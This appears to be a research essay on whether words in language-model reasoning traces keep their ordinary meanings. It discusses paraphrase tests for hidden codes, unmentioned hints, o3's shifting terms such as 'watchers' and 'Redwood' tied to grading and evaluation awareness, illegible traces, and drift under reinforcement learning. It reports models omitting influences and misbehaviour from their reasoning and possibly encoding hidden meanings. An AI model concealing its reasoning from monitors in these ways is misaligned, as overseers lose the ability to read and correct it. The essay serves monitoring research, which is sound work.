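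They also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one question, 30 per cent of "Huhulians" own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The question asks what percentage of all Huhulians have at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and answered 7.2 per cent. When they changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning, the model then calculated 6 per cent, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67 per cent.

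The intermediate figure of 6 is more informative than the change in the answer. A model that used the number as an arbitrary signal might also have changed its answer when the number was altered, but it would have been unlikely to arrive at exactly 20 per cent of 30 per cent. The model used the altered number as "20%" is ordinarily used. This supports the ordinary reading on a use-based account of reference, and a public-language account gives the same result.

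The model's answers with and without written reasoning differed more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three tests of school science. This suggests the model could usually answer the science questions without the text, but it doesn't show that the words were meaningless. A teacher who already knows why ice floats can still write an explanation in which "ice" refers to ice. OpenAI's study of monitorability found that newer models can solve more problems without written reasoning, so their answers are likely to depend on it less often.

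If researchers reword a trace as the model writes it, the model may do worse just because the style is unfamiliar. They can allow for this by training a model on reworded traces before testing it. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind on Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic trained the earlier base model on traces that Mythos produced after its reward training, using either the originals or paraphrases of them. The two versions performed similarly. *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of the model, puts the success rate on maths problems at about 86 per cent for both. This is good evidence that, at least in maths, the model was not relying on a code hidden in its punctuation or choice of synonyms.

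Sheffield and colleagues report that, without such training, rewording can moderately reduce performance, for example because it removes words that express doubt. Removing those words changes the meaning, since "the answer may be 12" does not mean the same as "the answer is 12". A model that does worse without "may" could have been relying on the word's ordinary meaning, so a drop in performance is a sign of a hidden code only if the paraphrase preserved the meaning.

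A good result on a paraphrase test has limits too. Suppose both Catalan programs can read numbers written as words, and each has written its first four numbers. The table shows what each program writes next if we change the fourth.

| Change to the last number | Ordinary program writes | Shifted program writes | Formula applied to the shifted numbers at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 24 | 594 |
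| Written as a word | 14 | 24 | 594 |
| Raised by one | 16 | 26 | 616 |

Rewording affects neither program, so a paraphrase test would not detect the shift. A reader who knew the formula could detect it by comparing the results with what the formula predicts when the numbers are taken at face value, and could check further by raising a number by one. But both checks assume an ordinary reading of the formula. As in the permutation argument, someone could reinterpret the multiplication and addition as well as the numbers, and the results would fit the formula again.

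Sheffield and colleagues recognise that a hidden meaning can survive paraphrasing. A model could in principle use "good" to mean bad throughout its reasoning, and replacing "good" with "fine" would preserve that meaning. They think it would be hard for a model to stumble on a sophisticated scheme of this kind. They also describe an extreme case in which developers train a separate small model to encode arbitrary data in English sentences so that the data survives paraphrasing. The text would pass every paraphrase test, although what it said would probably have nothing to do with the larger model's reasoning. Nobody would build such a system by accident, so the case mainly shows that passing the test is not enough to establish that the words have their ordinary meanings.

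*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports a test in which a GPT-OSS model had to extract the answers from finished reasoning about problems from AIME 2025, a maths competition. Blanking out every letter in the reasoning raised accuracy from 91.3 to 96.0 per cent, while blanking out every digit reduced it to zero.

With the letters gone, the model could still copy the right number from the reasoning, even though little was left to indicate whether a number counted dancers or measured an angle. The reasoning was already complete and usually contained the answer as a number, so the model only had to find it. The words may have mattered earlier, when a model was working out which numbers to write. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the model that wrote the reasoning needed information about what the numbers referred to.

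### Hints that the reasoning does not mention

Much of the evidence that reasoning text is unfaithful comes from tests with hints. Researchers add a remark such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" to a question. If the model switches to B and its reasoning does not mention the professor, they count the reasoning as unfaithful.

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that omitting an influence differs from misreporting it, because many influences shape each answer and a short text cannot list them all. They accept that some reasoning is unfaithful, but deny that leaving a hint out of the text is enough to prove it.

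Zaman and Srivastava repeated the usual test on three small models with three kinds of hint: the professor's opinion, a label in the question's formatting code, and black squares beside the suggested answer. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning did not mention it at least 80 per cent of the time. They then applied other tests to these cases. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent for one model with the black squares. They also made the models unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For the smallest model, at least half of the traces that they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

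The program that checked traces for mentions of the hint was unreliable. Only 36 per cent of the traces it flagged actually mentioned the hint, and it found only 31 per cent of the real mentions. The researchers therefore repeated the dots and forgetting tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

They also sampled many traces for the same question. If the hint had shaped the reasoning but often went unmentioned, some of the traces should mention it. With the professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the hint was close to 90 per cent for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50 per cent for the other two small models. For the formatting label and the black squares, extra samples barely helped. The argument therefore works only for some hints and models. It also offers little help to someone reading a single trace, because the mention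 might be in a different one.

Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let $x$ be the question without the hint, $c$ the reasoning the model wrote for it, and $c_h$ the reasoning it wrote when the hint was there but went unmentioned. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the effect that passes through the reasoning is

$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

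where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions. The hint is absent from the question in both terms, so only the reasoning can make the difference. With the professor's opinion, the effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three tests. The reasoning was therefore not just a story that the model added after settling on an answer.

A result from Du and colleagues seems to conflict with this. When they added a hint to questions about who was in the wrong in a dispute, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58 to 15 per cent. But they left the hint in the prompt while measuring each step. A trace can add nothing when a hint in the prompt has already made the answer almost certain, and still carry the hint's influence into a prompt without it.

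None of this shows that the reasoning used words in an unusual way. If a trace never mentions the professor, it contains no word for the professor that could have the wrong referent, and the words it does contain may refer to what they seem to. The explanation for choosing Okafor likewise left out the manager's remark. It may be fairer to call such an explanation incomplete than unfaithful, but a reader who wants to know why Okafor got the job still needs the missing cause. The effect through the reasoning could come from the ordinary content of the argument or from some feature of its wording, and repeating the measurement with a paraphrase of $c_h$ would help to tell them apart.

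Zaman and Srivastava converted a model's intermediate states into likely words for traces that never mentioned the professor. Words from the hint often appeared in the results near "however", and in phrases such as "considering these" and "given these". A reader would take "these" to refer to the points the model has just made, but perhaps it also refers to the professor's opinion.

The evidence that "these" includes the professor's opinion is weak. The researchers searched for places where words from the hint appeared, and information about the professor could influence the sentence without being part of what "these" refers to. A better test would remove that information at the word "these" and then ask the model to list what it was considering. If the list stayed the same and only the final answer changed, the hint was an influence and not a referent. If the professor's opinion dropped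 off the list, that would be some reason to think "these" had included it.

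## Observations of words whose use changed during training

When a model's reasoning reads like ordinary English, the best starting assumption is that its words have their ordinary meanings. OpenAI's o3 is the best-documented exception. Its traces contain common words where few people would put them, and during training it increasingly used some of those words for different things.

OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research studied this vocabulary in 2025. They looked for extreme differences between how often words appeared in the traces and in general web text. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure ...*, "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" were far more common than expected. Some unusual words had fairly stable meanings. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, and "fudge" and "cunning" seemed to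 be associated with breaking rules. Others, such as "illusions" and "overshadow", changed meaning from one use to the next, often in cryptic phrases like "disclaim illusions".

A high count does not show that a word has a new meaning, since a trace about chess will contain "bishop" far more often than the web does. A word can also gain a new referent without becoming more common. The counts are therefore mainly useful for choosing which words to examine.

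*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a trace in which o3 mentions "watchers" who "might run tests". 1a3orn takes these to be people who might read the model's reasoning, which fits the ordinary meaning of "watcher". The referent of "illusions" in "vantage illusions parted illusions" is much harder to identify, and the word may refer to nothing.

1a3orn lists six possible causes of such language. One is that the model is developing a more efficient language, in which case the strange words would have a use and perhaps referents. Another is that the words are by-products of training, because rewarding a successful attempt makes everything in it slightly more likely, including a word that the model happened to repeat after some good reasoning. A third is that filler helps the model break out of a repetitive line of thought.

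Removing the words would help distinguish these causes. 1a3orn expects performance to fall a lot if the words are part of a working language, and little or not at all if they are by-products. But removing useful filler could also reduce performance, so a drop would not prove that the words referred to anything.

### Sorting uses by what they refer to

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracks o3's use of the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" during part of its training. In this part, OpenAI used *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to improve o3's abilities, and had not yet begun safety training. The researchers ran several checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages, on five groups of test scenarios and classified uses of the four words by whether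 they referred to something outside the scenario's story. In a story about a quiz, for example, the quiz's own scoreboard would be inside the story, and a program grading the model's answer would be outside it.

The model rarely used these words early in training. Later it used them more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the story. The number of outside references per thousand tokens would rise even if the model only used the words more often, so the increase in their share is better evidence that the referents changed. The early shares are less certain because there were few uses to classify.

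A single trace could not have revealed this. If a model working on sales data writes "the aggregator may drop late entries", a reader will assume that the aggregator is the program that combines the data, and may well be right. Another meaning becomes apparent only when the word also appears in scenarios where nothing combines anything. Even a thousand traces from the finished model would not show whether the use was new, because that requires a comparison with earlier checkpoints. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot these terms, which were less conspicuous than "disclaim" or "illusions".

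They do not report whether people or another model classified the uses, or how often different judges agreed. This could matter a great deal, because a judge can get the direction of a trend wrong. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how often two checkpoints of a different model, OLMo-3, revised their reasoning. One AI judge's labels implied that the rate had fallen from 26.0 to 12.9 per cent, but a panel of people found that it had risen from 1.3 to 15.9 per cent, and a second AI judge also found a rise. The audit covered only 60 sentences.

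A word's referent can also change while its meaning stays the same. "The kitchen" refers to different rooms in different houses but has the same meaning in each. Similarly, "the scoreboard" could still mean *the thing that keeps score* when the model applies it to whatever grades its answers. We would have better evidence of a new meaning if the model used "scoreboard" for things that keep no score. The ordinary meaning of "watchers" is probably enough to explain how the model uses that word.

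The model also used "reward", "grade" and "score" somewhat interchangeably, and in one trace it referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". This made it hard to answer questions like "Does the model think it is in training?" The researchers tried pushing the model's internal states along directions meant to separate evaluation from real use, and got mixed results. They take this as support for the view that that contrast is the wrong one for this model. The evidence is modest, since such an intervention can fail for other reasons, but it is a reason not to assume that two familiar words in a trace refer to two separate ideas.

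### What "Redwood" refers to

The evaluation group METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly attributed METR's tests to other organisations, such as the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya comment that this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for "nearly anything AI Safety or evaluation related". In their own scenarios, the word appeared more often than "OpenAI". Its uses varied, but most related to deception, evaluation or alignment. Some occurred when the model was apparently recalling similar tasks, which it may have made up.

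Imagine that a trace contains the sentence "This is a Redwood test", and that somebody else wrote the test.

| What "Redwood" refers to | Is the sentence true? | What would favour this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | No | The model withdraws the sentence when it learns who wrote the test |
| AI safety tests in general | Yes | The model keeps the word after learning this, and applies it to the same kinds of thing in many runs |
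| Nothing settled | No definite answer | The model explains the word differently each time, and little else in its reasoning depends on it |

On Kripke's historical-chain account, the name would still refer to Redwood Research, because the model presumably learned it from text by people who used it that way. A false belief about who writes safety tests would not change the referent, just as speakers in Kripke's example who credit Gödel with Schmidt's theorem still refer to Gödel.

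Koch's defence of borrowed names is weaker for a model that has had a lot of reinforcement learning. It depends on training that keeps the model's use of a word in line with its training text, and rewarding successful answers does not do that. Someone could accept the defence for a model that has only learned to predict text, but doubt that it covers "Redwood" in o3.

The second reading is that the word changed through use. Names can acquire new referents without anybody intending it, as "Madagascar" did, and brand names often become general words, as "hoover" did for vacuum cleaners in Britain. But "hoover" spread among speakers who copied and corrected one another, whereas separate runs of a model do not normally exchange messages. They do share weights, and training can carry a use from one run into later ones. That may be enough for a new referent if reference depends on a word's role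 inside the system, but not if it depends on the public language, because the public has not taken up the new use.

The word may also have no settled referent. A word can be reliably associated with a subject without naming it, as "amen" is with prayer. If the uses of "Redwood" share only a loose theme, the best interpretation of the model may not assign the word a single referent.

A simple experiment would be to state in the prompt that Apollo Research wrote the test. If the model then wrote "Apollo" where it would otherwise have written "Redwood", it was probably using "Redwood" as the name of an organisation. If it wrote "Apollo's redwood test", "redwood" would look more like a general term. It would also help to trace how the model used the word over training. If nearly all the early uses were about the organisation and later ones extended to other safety tests, that would suggest the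 word's meaning changed through use. If the uses were mixed from the start, the model may never have had a definite use for the word.

If "Redwood" is the model's word for safety testing, a developer who reads "Redwood will see this" should ask why the model expects to be tested. A developer who takes the word literally might instead look for a real arrangement between the two organisations that the model had somehow learned about.

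### Unreadable traces

The traces that mention "watchers" and "Redwood" are misleading partly because they are often readable. Other research examines reasoning that hardly anyone could follow. Jose (2025) studied 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* and reported that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, as well as QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning before giving coherent answers. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions and in larger models trained in the same way. Cutting the reasoning off at a legibility threshold reduced accuracy by 53 per cent.

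Some of this depended on how the hosting company ran the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated the R1 test with the same code but a different hosting company. An AI judge scored the traces, giving less legible text higher scores.

| Result for R1 on 100 hard science questions | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
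| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

On the questions where the original traces were least legible, 78 per cent of the original host's answers were wrong, compared with 48 per cent of the new host's. If the strange text had been an efficient private language, the version of the model that wrote it should not have done worse. The original host had probably set up the model badly.

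Jose found this convincing and accepted that the paper does not support some of its claims. But Jose still thinks the illegible text may have helped the model, since reasoning can help a model even when clearer reasoning would have helped more. The drop in accuracy after truncation is consistent with this but not decisive, because truncation can also remove readable reasoning that would have come later.

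Legibility is hard to measure. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that studies define it inconsistently, and that a trace can be coherent line by line while skipping steps that only a strong model could fill in. The forum post *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes the limitations of AI judges and the difficulty of reproducing OpenAI's strange traces in open models. The main limitation for questions about reference is that a judge looking for nonsense has no reason to object to a sentence like "The watchers may check this", so a trace can get a perfect legibility score and still mislead readers about what its words refer to.

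### Whether reinforcement learning makes words drift

In online discussions in 2026, Schoen argued that words will by default change meaning when developers reward only successful outcomes and do nothing to prevent the change. On this view, the result is more like a person's private notes, which grow harder for others to read over time, than a new language. Nostalgebraist and 1a3orn replied that the result depends on the details of training, especially the kind of reasoning text in the model's earlier training data.

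Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that this kind of reward at least permits drift. If $x$ is a question, $z$ a reasoning trace and $y$ the right answer, the expected reward on that question is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

where $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities. The reward depends on the trace only through the answer. A model could write "lamp" for "dog" throughout its reasoning, treat "lamp" as meaning dog, and lose nothing. By contrast, a model that learns to imitate a fixed collection of traces can drift only so far from human language before it does worse at imitating them.

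The proof shows that drift can happen, not that it will. Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, which sounds like bad news for anyone who wants readable reasoning. But they measure drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{HL}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

which is the average distance, in a standard statistical sense, between the traces and answers people would produce, $P^{HL}$, and those the model produces. A model could score high on this measure by changing only its answers. If it solved a problem that people usually get wrong, it would count as having drifted even if it explained the solution in plain English. So the theorem does not show that keeping words to their ordinary meanings must reduce performance.

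Their experiments provide better evidence of what happens in practice. They trained three small models on school maths problems, either by imitation or by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, with five runs of each kind per model. Other models then read part of each trace, without the question, and tried to guess the answer it was leading to. On a scale where zero means the two kinds of training produced equally readable traces, reinforcement learning scored −0.24 overall for Llama, −0.17 for Gemma and +0.02 for Qwen. The Llama and Gemma reinforcement learning runs were also harder for one another to read than the imitation runs were, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own way.

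Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour. Their results give some support to both sides. Odd language appeared although nobody rewarded it, as Schoen would expect, but it depended on the starting model. The study covered only three small models and one set of problems.

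In one of the Llama traces, the model is asked how much John pays to have his newly adopted dog groomed if the groomer charges $100 and gives a 30 per cent discount. The model writes "The cost of the dog is $100", takes off the discount, and correctly concludes that the grooming costs $70. Sullivan and Koller think it confused the price of the dog with the price of the grooming. But "the cost of the dog" may have become the model's phrase for the grooming bill, or it might loosely mean what John is spending on the dog that day. Checking how the model uses the phrase in other problems would help to decide between these readings. A reader who has the question can follow the calculation under any of them.

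Schoen's best evidence is the data on o3, because the changes in "watchers" and the other words came before the safety training. According to Schoen, the long strings of repeated words came mostly from the safety training, so they should not distract from the earlier shifts in meaning. Sullivan and Koller report a second example, R1-Zero, whose developers found that its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read, and that a penalty for mixing languages made it more readable but reduced performance.

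Those on the other side point out that many models write much more ordinary English than o3, even though some are more capable and some probably had more reinforcement learning. 1a3orn also examined traces from DeepSeek V3.2 that look like the beginnings of a compressed language. The model shortens "Dog" to "Dg", for example, even though this takes two tokens instead of one. Some of its Chinese phrases contain a wrong character that sounds like the right one, a mistake people make when typing Chinese phonetically. The model does not type, so it probably picked up these habits from people's hurried notes.

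Many models write "wait" before reconsidering a step, and the history of this word also suggests that much of the vocabulary is inherited. Kou and colleagues examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from starting points that hardly ever used it. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but only one model began to use "wait" with any frequency. In OLMo-3, the word became common when the developers added reasoning text to the training data, and reinforcement learning then raised its rate from 4.9 to 12.4 per thousand tokens. Reinforcement learning eliminated "wait" from another model that the researchers had first taught to write it. But "wait" is a single word with an ordinary use, so its history is weak evidence about whether nouns like "scoreboard" get new referents.

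Schoen replies that readable traces from other companies are poor evidence, because those companies may have trained the reasoning text itself. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in around 8 per cent of episodes. Nostalgebraist objects that no trace could count against Schoen's view if strange traces support it and hidden training can always explain away readable ones. OpenAI trained o3's reasoning text directly during safety training, and by Schoen's own account that made the repetition worse.

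The evidence shows that drift can happen in a major model without anybody aiming for it, but not yet that drift is the default. To make progress, researchers would need to give several starting models the same reinforcement learning, with no pressure on the reasoning text, and track what particular words referred to at each checkpoint, not just count nonsense.

Nobody seems to have published data on such changes for the models of late 2026. OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in the forum post *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning. The model could be leaving information out without any word changing its meaning. Users have also complained about the style of recent Claude models, and somebody has built a translator for it. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated;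 only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Programmers already talk about "landing" a change, so this looks more like dense professional jargon than a new use of the word.

### Which words a reader can take at face value

Readers can usually assume a word has its ordinary meaning when they can check it against something outside the trace. If the model writes a job applicant's name, the name is in the prompt. If it writes a file name in a command, the computer opens that file. If it writes a number in a calculation, the reader can redo the calculation.

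Readers need to be more careful with words for things the prompt doesn't mention, such as who might be watching, how somebody will grade the answer, or which organisation is behind a task. They have little evidence besides the trace, and the ordinary meaning gives them only a rough description. "Watchers" probably refers to somebody or something that watches, but that could be the user, the developer's staff or an automatic monitor. Comparing many runs would show what the model expects the watchers to see and do, which would narrow the candidates. The same comparison is needed when an organisation's name appears in a surprising place.

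The word "wait" refers to nothing, but it can still mislead a reader who treats it as a sign of an error. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions with and without an arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it appeared after 47.1 per cent of the solutions with an error and 19.9 per cent of those without. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7 and 25.4 per cent. "Wait" became slightly better evidence of an error, since it was now about 2.9 times as likely to follow a solution with an error as one without, up from 2.4. But it also appeared more often when there was no error. Anyone using the word to detect errors would have to measure these rates again for each new version of the model.

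Anyone who can run a model and see its reasoning can compare its use of a word across prompts. To find out whether that use changed during training, they also need earlier checkpoints, and to find out where it came from, they may need the training data too. OLMo-3's developers released its intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders could trace "wait" to a particular stage of training. Only OpenAI can do the same for "watchers" and "Redwood" in o3.
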